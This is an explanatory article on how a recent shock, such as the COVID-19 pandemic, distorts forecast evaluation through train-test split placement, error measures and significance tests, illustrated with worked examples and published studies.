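# Evaluating forecasting models when a recent shock sits at the end of the data

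## What a forecast evaluation measures, and what a late shock changes

A time series records one quantity at successive dates, such as monthly retail sales or daily hospital admissions. Forecast evaluation measures how accurately a model predicts later values of the series. The usual method is to hide the latest observations, forecast them from the earlier ones, and average the errors. This method is unreliable when the hidden period is filled by a shock, a large and unusual event that moves the series far from its earlier pattern. For example, a forecaster who hid the last twelve months of data at the end of 2020 would have picked the model that forecast best during the COVID-19 pandemic, then used it in years that might be very different.

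### Terms

The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use. The target is the observation the forecast is later scored against, and the horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the target. For example, a forecast of September's sales from data through June has a horizon of three months. The forecaster fits the model to the training data and keeps back the test data, also called held-out data, for scoring.

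Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000), a review of choices that forecasters had been making without formal analysis. A fixed-origin evaluation, or single split, divides the series once into earlier training data and later test data. A rolling-origin evaluation forecasts from many successive origins and pools the errors. As the origin moves forward, an expanding window keeps all the training data, while a rolling window drops the oldest values to stay the same length. At each origin, the forecaster can re-estimate the model's coefficients (recalibration) or only feed it the new observations (updating). For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, recalibration and more than one test period.

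### Error measures and benchmarks

The forecast error e is the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose a series is at 100 in June, a model forecasts 100, 100 and 104 for the next three months, and the outcomes are 102, 97 and 110. The errors are 2, −3 and 6, and the three common measures have the following values.

- Mean squared error: MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n = (4 + 9 + 36) / 3 ≈ 16.3
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE ≈ 4.0
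- Mean absolute error: MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n = (2 + 3 + 6) / 3 ≈ 3.7

RMSE and MAE are in the units of the series, which makes them easier to interpret than MSE. Squaring gives large misses more weight. The miss of 6 accounts for 55% of the total absolute error here but 73% of the total squared error.

The best forecast also depends on the measure. The constant forecast that minimizes MSE is the mean of the outcomes, while the median minimizes MAE. For outcomes of 100, 98 and 84, the mean is 94 and the median is 98. A forecaster who expects an occasional collapse should therefore lower the forecast to allow for it if the score is MSE, but hardly at all if it is MAE.

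An error of 3.7 is hard to judge without a benchmark, a simple forecast that any serious model should beat. The most common benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. In the example, it gives 100 three times, with errors of 2, −3 and 10 and an MAE of 5, so the model's error is about a quarter lower. For a seasonal series, the equivalent forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier.

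Skipping this comparison can hide the fact that a model is less accurate than the naive forecast. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) tests the naive forecast on an exchange-rate dataset that several papers on neural networks had used without it. At a horizon of 720 days, the naive forecast had an MSE of 0.817, compared with the 1.447 reported for Autoformer, one of the published networks.

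### What the test data stand in for

The forecaster wants to know the expected loss on the forecasts the model will make in use, where the loss is whatever penalty the chosen measure attaches to an error. With T as today's date, h as the horizon and squared error as the loss, that quantity is

E[(y_{T+h} − ŷ_{T+h})²],

where y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast. Nobody can compute it, because the outcomes do not exist yet. An evaluation puts the average loss on the test data in its place, and the substitution is only as good as the resemblance between the test period and the period to come. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, made this a principle: test methods in situations that resemble the actual one. The ideal is to forecast the real future and wait, and few people can wait.

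The test data do not have to come last in time. Armstrong reports that the econometrician Henri Theil ran an input-output model backwards as well as forwards. For agriculture, forestry and fishing, the RMSE one year out was 4.0 in both directions, and eight years out it was 12.5 backwards and 11.0 forwards. For basic metals, the eight-year figures were further apart, at 39.8 backwards and 48.2 forwards. Earlier years worked fairly well as a test where the same process had been operating.

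When the process drifts, older observations are plentiful but may mislead, and the more relevant recent ones are few. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) treats evaluation as an estimation problem with this trade-off and uses the data to choose how far back the window of test results should reach. This suits cases where the latest data are the best guide to what comes next. After a shock they may be the worst guide available, yet any window that runs up to the present includes them.

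### Why time order matters

In most of machine learning, the analyst shuffles the data and holds out a random part. With a time series, this puts observations in the training data that come later than some of those in the test set. If March 2020 is in the test set while February and April are in the training set, the model only has to fill a gap between two known months, but a forecaster in February 2020 did not have April's figure.

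Hewamalage and colleagues cite theory and experiments that support an exception for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from a fixed number of its own past values. Random splits work for these models as long as they leave no correlation in their errors. The result holds only for stationary series, whose mean, variance and dependence over time stay the same, so it does not apply to a series that has just dropped to a new level.

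Keeping the test data at the end does not always keep information about the future out of the training data. In another experiment, Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series in which each value equals the last plus a random step, so no method can truly beat the naive forecast. They then split the series into fast and slow components before modelling it. When they repeated the split at each origin, using only past data, the model's RMSE was 5.65, against 3.46 for the naive forecast. When they split the whole series once, including the test period, the model's RMSE fell to 3.12. The model appeared to beat the naive forecast because the slow components had carried information about the future into the training data.

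Information about a shock can also reach a model through other series that the shock hit at the same time. This matters most for time series foundation models, which developers train once on a huge collection of series and then apply to series outside it. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on a mixed collection that included seven stock indices, then had it forecast an eighth, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. The MAE up to 1 May was about 217 when the data for the seven indices stopped at December 2019, and about 190 when they ran through 2020, although the network was never trained on the S&P 500 itself. The two versions performed equally well over the rest of the test period.

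A newer measurement looks more reassuring, but it does not overturn the stock-index result. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared forecasts for rain gauges that were in the training data of Chronos, a family of foundation models, with forecasts for nearby gauges that were not. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that any advantage from training on a gauge's data was below about 5 to 6% of the loss. Both groups of gauges had recorded the same storms, so the comparison measures only the benefit of training on the exact series and leaves out what a model learns from neighbouring gauges.

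Meyer and colleagues' remedy is to test only on observations later than anything in any competing model's training data. But such a test period can still be unrepresentative. Yang and colleagues found rainfall from 2024 onward easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010–2014, and the difference was about twice the gap they were trying to measure.

### Four things a shock can be

Suppose a monthly index has stayed within a point or two of 100 for years and has just fallen 16%, to 84. Any of at least four different events would produce that fall.

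| Kind of shock | What has changed | Possible next three values | Best forecast for next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief outlier | One observation | 100, 101, 99 | 100 |
| Level shift | The average, from 100 to 84 | 84, 85, 83 | 84 |
| Change in trend | The slope, from 0 to −16 a month | 68, 52, 36 | 68 |
| Rise in variance | The spread around 100 | 113, 95, 108 | 100, with a much wider interval |

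No statistical test on the existing data can distinguish between an outlier, a level shift, a change in trend and a rise in variance. To model an outlier, an analyst adds a variable to the regression that is 1 in the shock month and 0 in every other month. The variable for a level shift is 0 before the shock and 1 from then on. For a change in trend, it is 0 before the shock, then 1, 2, 3 and so on. While the shock month is the last one in the data, all three variables are a row of zeros and a final 1, so each fits the fall perfectly with a coefficient of −16. They will first differ next month, when their entries will be 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A rise in variance needs no extra variable, since a single surprising value could also be the first draw from a wider distribution.

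One more month of data may not show which kind of shock occurred. A next value of 85.6, for example, would rule out a one-month outlier, but it would be equally consistent with a level shift plus ordinary noise and with a disturbance that fades by a tenth each month and eventually vanishes.

Official statisticians faced a shock at the end of their data in the spring of 2020. In *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020), dated 26 March, Eurostat told national offices to treat the first crisis observation as at least an additive outlier, meaning a one-off departure, and to revise the label to a transitory change or a level shift as further data came in. Eurostat pointed out that using the provisional label meant assuming the underlying trend was unaffected. Offices that expected otherwise could model a level shift from the start. Eurostat also preferred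 combining economic information with statistical criteria to relying on automatic detection alone.

Chen and Liu (1993) had reached a similar position from a statistical approach. They showed that detection procedures may lack the information to determine an outlier's type near the end of a series, and saw this as a possible justification for combining forecasts with judgement.

### Three uses of held-out data

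Forecasters use held-out data to tune a model, to choose between models, and to estimate how accurate the chosen model will be. It is good practice to estimate accuracy on separate data, because the lowest error among many candidates is partly due to luck. A late shock harms each of these uses in a different way.

Tuning chooses the values that fitting does not set. Exponential smoothing, for example, moves the previous forecast some fraction of the way towards the latest observation, and the forecaster can choose that fraction by testing values on held-out data. If the forecast was 100 and the index came in at 84, a fraction of 1 gives 84 for the next month and a fraction of 0.1 gives 98.4. If the index then stays at 84, a fraction of 1 gives no error and a fraction of 0.1 misses by 14.4. If the index returns to 100, a fraction of 1 misses by 16 and a fraction of 0.1 misses by 1.6. That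 one month can determine which fraction the forecaster chooses, and the model then uses it in every later forecast.

The choice between models depends only on the difference in their errors, so a shock that affects them all equally can leave the choice unchanged. Suppose model A misses by 2 in each of eleven ordinary months, model B misses by 2.5, and both miss by 16 in the shock month. Their mean squared errors (MSEs) are 25.0 and 27.1, so A still ranks first. But if B happens to miss the shock month by 15, its MSE drops to 24.5 and it ranks ahead of A, even though it was less accurate in the other eleven months.

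A late shock distorts a model's reported accuracy even when the models are ranked correctly. Model A's error is 2 in an ordinary month and 16 in the shock month, so its RMSE over the twelve months is 5. If such a shock comes in one month out of 240, or once in twenty years, the expected squared error is (239 × 4 + 256) / 240 ≈ 5.05, and the RMSE is about 2.2. Someone who set safety stocks or cash reserves in proportion to an RMSE of 5 would hold more than twice as much as they would using 2.2.

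An evaluation can just as easily underestimate the error. If the test period contains no shock, the measured error holds only until one arrives. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that when an abrupt break lies in the future but not in the data, even a rolling-origin evaluation will grossly underestimate the error. The shock frequency of one month in 240 has to come from outside the test data, and for most series nobody knows that frequency well.

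## What goes wrong with a single train-test split

A single split can fall before, during or after a recent shock. The split's position determines whether the shock distorts the ranking of the models, the settings chosen in tuning, the reported error or the starting level of the forecasts.

| Position of the split | Ranking | Tuned settings | Reported error | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
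| Before the shock (shock in the test data) | Favours forecasts that lean in the direction of the shock | Suit the shock, if the same data serve for tuning | Too high for normal periods | Normal |
| Inside the shock | Can change if the split moves by one period | Suit the onset but not the recovery | Too high or too low | Partway through the shock |
| After the shock (shock at the end of the training data) | Favours slow models if the series recovers, fast ones if it does not | Suit the shock, because tuning usually relies on the latest training data | Too high if the series recovers; otherwise too low, because the test contains no shock | Off by the full size of the shock if the series recovers |

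### The shock in the test data

In a hypothetical example, quarterly model A misses by 1 in a normal quarter and by 8 in a shock quarter, while quarterly model B misses by 1.5 and 6. The test period has four quarters, two of them in a shock.

- MSE of A = (1² + 1² + 8² + 8²) / 4 = 32.5
- MSE of B = (1.5² + 1.5² + 6² + 6²) / 4 ≈ 19.1

B ranks first by a wide margin, although A is more accurate in every normal quarter. The shock also raises A's RMSE to 5.7, nearly six times its usual error. Switching to the MAE does not correct the ranking, since B's error is still lower, at 3.75 against 4.5 for A.

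B could still be the right choice if shocks were common enough, since over a long period it has the lower MSE if they take up more than about 4% of quarters, or one in 23. In the test they take up half. A longer test reduces their share, and over forty quarters with the same two shocks, the models have almost the same MSE.

### Hip replacements in Italy

The same reversal appears in real data from Italian hospitals. *Total hip arthroplasty in Italy* (Ciminello, Cuccu and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the yearly number of planned hip replacements, which grew from 68,270 in 2001 to 122,777 in 2023. The number fell 16% in 2020, when Italy suspended elective surgery, then recovered quickly.

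They fitted six models to data from 2001–2019. Four were standard in the field (logistic, Poisson, logarithmic and inverse/power regression), and two were new to it (a Poisson log-normal regression and a hierarchical Poisson regression with temporal effects). They then scored the forecasts for 2020–21 and 2022–23 separately. The table gives the MSEs in millions.

| Model | Training, 2001–2019 | Test, 2020–21 | Test, 2022–23 |
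|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Poisson | 0.05 | 171.8 | 14.5 |
| Inverse/power | 2.04 | 136.5 | 23.3 |
| Logistic | 1.94 | 123.6 | 34.5 |
| Poisson | 1.90 | 122.7 | 34.5 |
| Poisson log-normal | 1.95 | 116.8 | 40.6 |
| Logarithmic | 2.80 | 97.8 | 78.5 |

The hierarchical model was the worst of the six in 2020–21 and the best in 2022–23, while the logarithmic model went from best to worst. The rest of the order also reversed, except that the Poisson model stayed just ahead of the logistic one.

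One test covering all four years would have hidden this. Averaging the two test columns puts the hierarchical model last, at 93.2, and the Poisson model first, at 78.6. Each test period has only two years, so the published mean and spread of the squared errors determine the sizes of both yearly misses. In 2020–21 the hierarchical model missed by about 18,200 operations in one year and 3,500 in the other. The larger miss must belong to 2020, and it accounts for 89% of the model's squared error over the four years.

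The logarithmic model probably did well in 2020–21 because its forecasts were too low for normal times. Suppose a series is normally at 100, and one model forecasts 100 while another forecasts 95. If the outcome is 84, the squared errors are 256 and 121, so the biased forecast has the smaller error. When the series returns to 100, the squared errors are 0 and 25.

The yearly misses fit this explanation. In 2020, the logarithmic model missed by about 14,000 and the hierarchical model by 18,200. Both forecasts were almost certainly too high, since an equally large miss in the other direction would have meant forecasting a far deeper collapse than the real one. If so, the logarithmic forecast was about 4,200 operations lower. The logarithmic model missed by only about 400 in 2021, then by about 7,200 and 10,300 once volumes had recovered. This remains an inference, because the published tables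 contain only squared errors, which do not show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

The hierarchical model forecasts 1.2 times as many operations in 2050 as in 2019, and the logarithmic model forecasts 1.6 times as many. A planner who relied on the 2020–21 errors would have chosen the logarithmic model and prepared for three times as much growth. Ciminello and colleagues advised caution about the pandemic years and preferred the hierarchical model, which had also done best in a rolling-origin test on the data before 2020. The hierarchical model's later record still covers only two years, in which its RMSE was about 3,800, compared with 225 in training.

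### Two studies that divided the test period

Two studies from 2026 also scored the pandemic years separately, and in both, the leading model changed. They provide weaker evidence than the Italian study that the pandemic caused the change.

Kisa and Kisa (2026), in *Infant mortality across EU health systems*, trained models on data for 25 countries from 2000 to 2017 and tested them on 2018–2022. Their benchmark, persistence, repeated each country's 2017 rate for all five years. They reported R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the test-period average. Over the full test period, persistence came first with an R² of 0.737. Gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, scored 0.711.

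Persistence led in 2018–19 with 0.806, but gradient boosting edged ahead in 2020–22, by 0.687 to 0.678. The pandemic is one possible reason for this very small difference, and the longer forecast horizon is another. Every forecast started from 2017, and a rate carried forward for five years has more time to go out of date than one carried forward for one year.

The ranking also changed between two periods without a pandemic. When Kisa and Kisa trained models on 2000–2014 and tested them on 2015–2017, a neural network came first with 0.871, and persistence scored 0.802. The same kind of network scored 0.464 on 2018–2022, and retraining it from ten random starting points produced scores from 0.227 to 0.595. A single split can therefore give an unreliable ranking even without a shock, especially when a model's result depends partly on chance.

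Şahin, Aylı and Paksoy (2026), in *Forecasting the Dialysis Burden in Japan*, trained seven models on data from 1983–2017. They tested the models and an ensemble, a weighted average of the seven, on data from 2018–2022, and measured the average error as a percentage of the outcome. The number of dialysis patients peaked at 349,700 in 2021 and fell in 2022, possibly in part because of pandemic deaths.

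| Mean absolute percentage error, number of patients | 2018–19 | 2020–22 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.09% | 1.67% | 1.03% |
| Ensemble | 0.71% | 0.62% | 0.60% |

For the total number of patients, the models' ranking changed between the two periods, although Şahin and colleagues describe the rankings as stable. Exponential smoothing was far more accurate before the pandemic, and the ensemble was more accurate during it. For new patients per year, the ensemble was the most accurate in both periods, with errors of 0.34% and 0.57%.

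The ensemble also had an unfair advantage. Şahin and colleagues weighted each model in inverse proportion to its error in 2018–2022, then scored the ensemble on those same years. They tried several combinations and kept the one with the best results. The 0.60% therefore partly measures fit, and the weights partly reflect the models' errors during the pandemic.

Those weights affect the forecast for 2050. Exponential smoothing projects 397,393 patients, a rise of 14%, while the ensemble projects 322,454, a fall of 7%. The fall depends on a cubic polynomial regression, which received 11.2% of the weight for its accuracy in the five test years but forecasts negative patient numbers from 2044. The forecasts of four other models, multiplied by their published weights, add up to about 326,200 patients in 2050, so the ensemble can end up below that only if the polynomial contributes a large negative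 number.

### A test of something else

A shock in the test data can also change what the test measures. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes forecasts of clinical assessments, with training data from before the pandemic and test data entirely from during it. The patients in the test were much sicker. The share with recorded gastrointestinal dysfunction rose from 26.5% to 53.8%, and the share with cerebral dysfunction from 42.3% to 69.2%. The paper concludes that the comparison measures robustness to a large change in the mix of patients, rather than to the passage of time.

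In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), errors in economic forecasts rose sharply in 2020–2022, doubling in some cases, and persistence fell to the bottom of the ranking. For infant mortality in the same years, persistence was almost level with the leader, so the pandemic did not favour one type of model everywhere.

Chronos and Moirai, two foundation models, performed best on the economic data. The paper credits their design, but their training data could also explain the result. Both models came out in 2024, and the data may have included related series that recorded the pandemic, as in the stock-index experiment by Meyer and colleagues.

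### The split inside the shock

When the split falls inside the shock, the training data contain its beginning and the test data contain the rest. Moving the split by one month can then reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a monthly index runs 100, 92, 84, 92, 100, and one model repeats the last value while another repeats the last change. The first model has the smaller test error if the training data end at 84, but the second does if they end a month later.

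| Last month in training | Next outcome | Repeat the last value | Repeat the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second month (92) | 84 | Forecast 92, misses by 8 | Forecast 84, exact |
| Third month (84) | 92 | Forecast 84, misses by 8 | Forecast 76, misses by 16 |

The model that follows the trend looks perfect while the index is still falling and poor at the turning point. Neither result is much evidence of its accuracy in normal months.

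Many forecasters split their data by proportion, such as 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the boundary can fall inside a shock by accident. Chakraborty, Khan and Ghosal (2026), in *Assessing the informative value of macroeconomic indicators for public health forecasting*, used such a split on monthly US data. Training ended in January 2021, in the middle of what they define as the pandemic period, and the test ran from February 2021 to February 2025. They also repeated the test with short moving windows, training on twelve months and forecasting the next four.

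For spending on health care construction, the best model depended on the evaluation design. Under the single split, a neural network fitted with the L-BFGS optimization method had an RMSE of 3,971, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had 9,448. With moving windows, the random forest had the lowest RMSE, 1,814, and the network had 2,268. For the other two series, health care employment and applications to start health care businesses, the random forest had the lowest RMSE under both designs.

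The location of the split probably explains part of the difference. Construction spending accelerated in the second half of the pandemic period, after the training data ended. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast a value above the highest in that data. But the two designs also differ in the length of the training data and the years they test, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pandemic.

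A single split has a related weakness even when nothing unusual happens, because it tests a model that is fitted once and never updated. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) compares a single split with monthly refitting on daily air pollution at many monitoring sites. The single split fitted the models without the final quarter of the earlier data. The models ranked differently under the two approaches, and the size of the test set could not be the reason, because both approaches tested the same models on the last two years of data. After a shock, the gap between a model fitted once and one that keeps receiving new data is likely to be even larger.

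Some researchers place splits at different points of a shock. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026) uses three splits. One cuts the largest COVID-19 wave in half, another has a test period with no wave, and the last covers the end of the data. Comparing results across them shows whether a model's rank depends on the phase of the epidemic, although all three splits come from the same epidemic.

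### The shock at the end of the training data

If the training data end in the shock, the forecasts start from an abnormal level, even if the test data look normal. Suppose an index stands at 100 for nineteen months and falls to 84 in the twentieth, the last month of the training data. The table compares three simple forecasts of the next month.

| Forecast | Value | Miss if the index returns to 100 | Miss if it stays at 84 |
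|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 84.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all twenty months | 99.2 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Last value plus average monthly change | 83.2 | 16.8 | 0.8 |

The ranking depends almost entirely on whether the shock was brief or lasting, which is a property of the series, not the models. If the index recovers, every forecast that starts from the last value is too low. The third forecast's error also grows with the horizon, because one bad month gives it a downward trend of 0.84 a month. At twelve months, it forecasts 73.9, which is 26 too low.

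Tuning makes this worse, because forecasters usually choose settings on the last part of the training data, which here is the shock. A poor test result may then be accurate, but it is caused by the date on which training stopped. The same model trained up to a calmer date might do well.

Forecasts made after the evaluation can have the same problem. Şahin and colleagues assumed that the number of patients would broadly return to its earlier path, but they refitted their models on all the data through 2022 before projecting to 2050. Their projections therefore start from a year when pandemic deaths may have lowered that number. Ciminello and colleagues instead kept every year after 2019 out of the training data, which worked because the number of hip operations recovered. If the fall had been permanent, their forecasts would have started too high.

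### Thousands of series, one event

Testing on thousands of series does not make up for having only one test period. If a retailer tests two models on 10,000 products and one beats the other on most of them in 2020, that is strong evidence about 2020, but all the results come from the same pandemic.

The relevant quantity is the loss differential, the difference between two models' losses on the same target. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, write it for series i in period t as

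d_{it} = μ_i + λ_i f_t + ε_{it}.

Here μ_i is the lasting difference in accuracy on series i, which is what the forecaster wants to know. The term f_t is an event that all the series share, λ_i is how strongly series i responds to it, and ε_{it} is noise that is mostly separate for each series. Averaging over many series removes the noise but not the effect of the shared event, unless the responses cancel out.

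A simpler case shows how much this matters. Suppose each loss differential has variance σ², and any two series in the same period have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over n series is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

If the forecast errors of 1,000 series are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/1,000. If every pair of errors instead has correlation ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average is about 0.3σ², the same as for only 3.3 independent series. Going from 1,000 series to 10,000 makes almost no difference, since the equivalent number of independent series can never exceed 1/ρ.

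More periods do improve precision. Akgun and colleagues show that when the series share events, precision grows with the square root of the number of periods, rather than the square root of periods times series. They found strong evidence of shared movements in both a comparison of economic growth forecasts for 29 countries and one of inflation forecasts for 127. Their method estimates the influence of shared events from how they vary over time, so data containing one pandemic provide little information about the influence of pandemics. The method also assumes that the process generating shared events stays the same over time.

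The relevant correlation is between loss differentials, not between the series themselves. A shared shock distorts the comparison most when it favours one model on nearly every series, for example because that model's forecasts are generally lower.

This affects benchmarks for foundation models. Meyer and colleagues report that evaluations of these models typically use many series but split each one in time only once. Varying both the series and the test dates is better practice but not yet common.

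A large collection of series can show whether a model does better on food than on clothing, or whether its advantage depends on a few products. But the forecaster needs data from other kinds of shock to learn how the model would do in them.

### Choosing the split after seeing the data

Because the result depends so much on where the split falls, a forecaster may be tempted to try several splits and report the most favourable. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2011) measured how misleading this can be. They compared a benchmark regression with a larger one with extra predictors, refitting both as the data grew. For each split, they tested whether the larger model had a significantly lower MSE. If the extra predictors are useless, a test at the 5% level should wrongly favour the larger model 5% of the time.

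One simulation modeled a researcher who tries every split from 10% to 90% of the way through the data and keeps the best result. The researcher found a "significant" improvement 14.8% of the time with one useless predictor and nearly 22% of the time with five. Late splits, which leave a short test period, were the most likely to mislead. Even when the researcher searched only between 80% and 90%, the rate exceeded 10%.

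Early splits were also better at detecting useful predictors. In one of their examples, the test detected a useful predictor 45% of the time when initial training used the first quarter of the data, and 33% of the time when it used the first three quarters. A short test period at the end of the data is therefore a poor choice even without a shock, and a shock makes it worse.

Their remedy has three steps.

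1. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the extra predictors were useless, for every split in the chosen range.
2. Take the smallest p-value.
3. Compare it with a stricter threshold that allows for the search. For one extra predictor and splits from 10% to 90%, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level.

The correction can change a conclusion. Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the yield gap between safer and riskier corporate bonds helped forecast US stock returns. The smallest p-value was 3% before the correction and above 10% after it. As a simpler safeguard, they suggest always reporting the result for a split at the halfway point alongside any other.

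This remedy solves the problem of searching for a favourable split, but not the problem of a shock at the end of the data. Every test period ends on the same date, so moving the start changes how much the shock counts without removing it. In the earlier example, if the shock covers the last two quarters, B beats A whether the test covers the last two, four or eight quarters, because all three tests include those two observations.

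The theory behind the corrected threshold also assumes that the variances and relationships in the data stay constant, which a shock may well violate. A result can also pass the stricter test because of one unusual stretch. When Hansen and Timmermann used the dividend yield to forecast stock returns, their smallest p-value was below 0.1%, which passes easily. But the improvement came mainly from the late 1990s onwards, and they acknowledged that a structural break might explain it.

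## Why a few observations decide error averages and significance tests

A shock of two or three periods can outweigh years of normal data when the score uses squared errors. Suppose a model misses by 1 in each of 79 normal quarters and by 10 in one shock quarter. Its squared errors add up to 79 + 100 = 179, so the shock quarter accounts for 56% of its MSE. The same quarter accounts for only 11% of its MAE (10 out of 89). If the miss is 20 instead of 10, the shares rise to 84% and 20%.

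Squaring also changes how much a lead over another model is worth. The difference between two squared errors is

e₁² − e₂² = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ + e₂),

so the same lead counts for more when both errors are large. A model that misses by 2 while its rival misses by 3 gains 9 − 4 = 5. If the misses are 40 and 41, it gains 1,681 − 1,600 = 81. The lead is one point in both cases, but it counts sixteen times as much in the shock.

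### Measures that give extreme errors less weight

Suppose monthly sales are 100 for nine months and fall to 50 in the tenth. A steady model forecasts 102 in the normal months and 90 in the shock month. A responsive model, which follows a noisy indicator, forecasts 103 and 80. The steady model is closer to actual sales in nine of the ten months, but it does better on only two of these five measures.

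| Measure | Steady model | Responsive model | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 163.6 | 98.1 | Responsive |
| Mean absolute error | 5.8 | 5.7 | Responsive, barely |
| Mean squared error in logarithms | 0.035 | 0.023 | Responsive |
| Mean of error ÷ benchmark's error that month | 0.53 | 0.74 | Steady |
| Median absolute error | 2 | 3 | Steady |

The MAE reduces the influence of the shock but doesn't remove it. It is also minimized by forecasting the median, which is wrong for anyone who needs a total. If insurance claims are 10 in each of eleven months and 130 in the twelfth, the median month is 10 and the mean is 20. An insurer that set aside the median every month would cover half of the year's claims.

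Only one of the two forms of scaled error helps here. The mean absolute scaled error divides a model's MAE by the naive forecast's average error on the training data. This makes series in different units comparable, but it cannot change how models rank on a given series because it divides all their errors by the same number. The measure in the table divides each error by a benchmark's error in the same month, which I assume is 4 in a normal month and 50 in the shock.

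Dividing each model error by the benchmark's error for the same month removes most of the shock month's weight, because the benchmark also misses badly then. But a quiet month in which the benchmark is almost exactly right can dominate the average. If the benchmark misses by 0.01 and the model misses by 2, the ratio is 200.

Whether logarithms help depends on the direction of the shock. If infections start at 100 and the forecast is also 100, the error is 900 when they rise to 1,000 but only 90 when they fall to 10. In logarithms, both errors are 2.3. Taking logarithms therefore reduces the weight of surges relative to collapses. In the sales example, the shock month supplies 98% of the steady model's squared error and 99% of its squared logarithmic error. Logarithms also require positive numbers, so they cannot be used for growth rates that can fall below zero.

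The median removes the shock's influence completely, along with any information about it. The steady model could have missed by 4,000 in the tenth month and its median error would still be 2. The median suits someone who wants to know about a typical month, but not someone who has to prepare for the worst one.

The forecaster should choose the measure based on the consequences of errors, before seeing the results. Trying five measures and reporting the most favourable creates the same problem as searching for a favourable split.

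### Nowcasts of euro-area GDP

A few quarters can decide how GDP forecasts rank, as Siliverstovs (2021) shows in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*. He tested nowcasts, which are estimates for a period whose official figure has not yet come out, of quarterly euro-area GDP growth over the 59 quarters from 2006Q1 to 2020Q3.

The main model tested was a dynamic factor model, which assumed that one unobserved factor drives both GDP and five monthly indicators. The indicators covered industrial production, industrial orders, two kinds of exports and economic sentiment. The benchmark was the historical mean, the average of all past growth rates. Siliverstovs also included an autoregressive model that used the last two growth rates. He refitted the models every quarter on an expanding window.

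He counted 14 of the quarters as recessions: five in the financial crisis, six in the European debt crisis and three in 2020. The table gives the MSEs. The MSEs for expansions are the same with and without 2020 because all three 2020 quarters count as recessions.

| Model | Expansions | Recessions to 2019 | All quarters to 2019 | Recessions including 2020 | All quarters including 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
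| Historical mean | 0.066 | 2.146 | 0.474 | 24.482 | 5.859 |
| Dynamic factor | 0.088 | 0.577 | 0.184 | 9.030 | 2.209 |
| Autoregressive | 0.080 | 1.959 | 0.449 | 75.365 | 17.944 |

Before COVID-19, the factor model's MSE was 61% lower than the historical mean's. But in expansions it was 33% higher. The factor model's total squared error was about 1 higher than the historical mean's over the 45 expansion quarters and about 216 lower over the 14 recession quarters. The 2020 quarters account for 199 of that 216.

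Adding 2020 to the test raised the overall gain only from 61% to 62%. That stability is misleading because the three new quarters supply about 92% of each model's total squared error. The 62% therefore depends almost entirely on forecasts for those three quarters, and it happens to be close to the earlier figure.

The autoregressive model went from 5% better than the historical mean to 206% worse, mostly because of one forecast. After being refitted on data through the collapse of 2020Q2, it predicted growth of −17.8% for 2020Q3, but actual growth was 12.7%. That 30.5-point miss accounts for about 88% of the model's squared error over nearly fifteen years.

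How two quarters are handled can change a model's average error over the whole sample. Siliverstovs recomputed the factor model's 2020 forecasts with its coefficients frozen at their end-2019 values. The forecast for 2020Q2 changed from −4.8% to −3.7%, against an outcome of −11.8%, and the forecast for 2020Q3 changed from 5.1% to 2.7%. Those two changes would raise the model's MSE for all 59 quarters from 2.2 to about 3.2.

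Siliverstovs concludes that without recessions nobody would consider the factor model. His figures support this, but the model's 33% loss in expansions is a percentage of a very small number. Its RMSE in expansions is 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for the benchmark, a difference that few users of GDP forecasts would notice. In the recessions before 2020, its RMSE is 0.76, compared with 1.46 for the benchmark. Someone who mainly needs warning of a downturn could reasonably choose the factor model, provided they know that its advantage comes from downturns.

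Two plots make this visible.

- **Cumulative difference.** Subtract one model's squared error from the other's in each quarter and plot the running total. A consistent advantage appears as a steady slope, while an influential quarter appears as a jump. Here the large jumps are in 2008Q4, 2009Q1, 2020Q2 and 2020Q3.
- **Reordered relative error.** Sort the quarters from the smallest difference to the largest, separately for expansions and recessions, and recalculate the relative MSE as each one enters. The factor model is 33% worse once all the expansions are in, and 62% better at the end.

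In the reordered plot, a model's percentage lead can shrink when a quarter it forecast better is added. In 2020Q1 the factor model had the smaller squared error, 14.7 against 16.9, but adding that quarter reduced its lead. Its error was only 13% lower that quarter, and its average lead over the quarters already included was much larger. The cumulative plot does not have this problem, so it better shows which model forecast a given quarter more accurately.

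### The Diebold–Mariano test

An average difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the standard check is the Diebold–Mariano (DM) test, published in 1995. It works on the loss differential, which for squared error is

d_t = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ².

A negative value means that forecast 1 was more accurate in period t. The test has three steps.

1. Average the differentials over the T test periods to get d̄.
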